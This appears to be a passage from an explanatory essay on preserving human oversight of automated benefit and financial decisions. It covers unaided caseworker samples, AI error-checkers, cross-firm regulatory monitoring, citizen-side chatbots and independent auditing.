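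The agency could keep 50 caseworkers who decide a random selection of claims without seeing the software's answers. They would handle 160,000 claims a year, or 1.6% of the total, which would preserve their skills and test the software. If the software were shut down, they could decide only 640 claims a day, but that might cover the people about to lose their homes.

### How AI could strengthen oversight

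AI could also make oversight much more thorough than it was when people did all the work. Suppose a checking system reads all 10 million files, finds 600 of the 1,000 rare errors and raises a false alarm in 0.5% of the other files. Staff then have about 50,600 files to examine, which takes five people. They would open 600 affected files, whereas the random sample would need twice as many staff to open ten. If the false alarm rate were 5%, examining the flagged files would take 52 people. The benefit depends on how precise the checker is and on whether it makes the same errors as the system it checks.

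AI could be especially useful for finding patterns across many cases or organisations. Mills warns that after an update to a widely used model, each firm may see only faint signs of trouble. For example, if 40 banks each receive five extra complaints a week, none may investigate, but a regulator that combines their data would see 200 a week. Mills recommends that the FCA monitor outcomes across firms in nearly real time, but no results yet show how well this would work.

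Similar software could read tribunal rulings. At the department that ran Robodebt, a language model could have read every ruling the appeals branch had no time for and listed the points on which the department kept losing.

Citizens could also use AI to check decisions. If Ana gave a chatbot her refusal letter, her payslips and the agency's rules, it could find that the agency had counted her back pay and help her write an objection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many problems of overseeing an automated state might disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests.

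Such help could widen inequality if only some people can afford it. Mills therefore proposes a free public service for financial guidance, with routes to debt advice and redress. In Mills's consumer research, about 26% of people trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, often without realising they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice was bad.

More justified appeals would correct more errors, but only if tribunals could hear them in time.

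An agency can ignore or hide what its own checking system finds, so an ombudsman or public auditor could run a separate system and publish the results.
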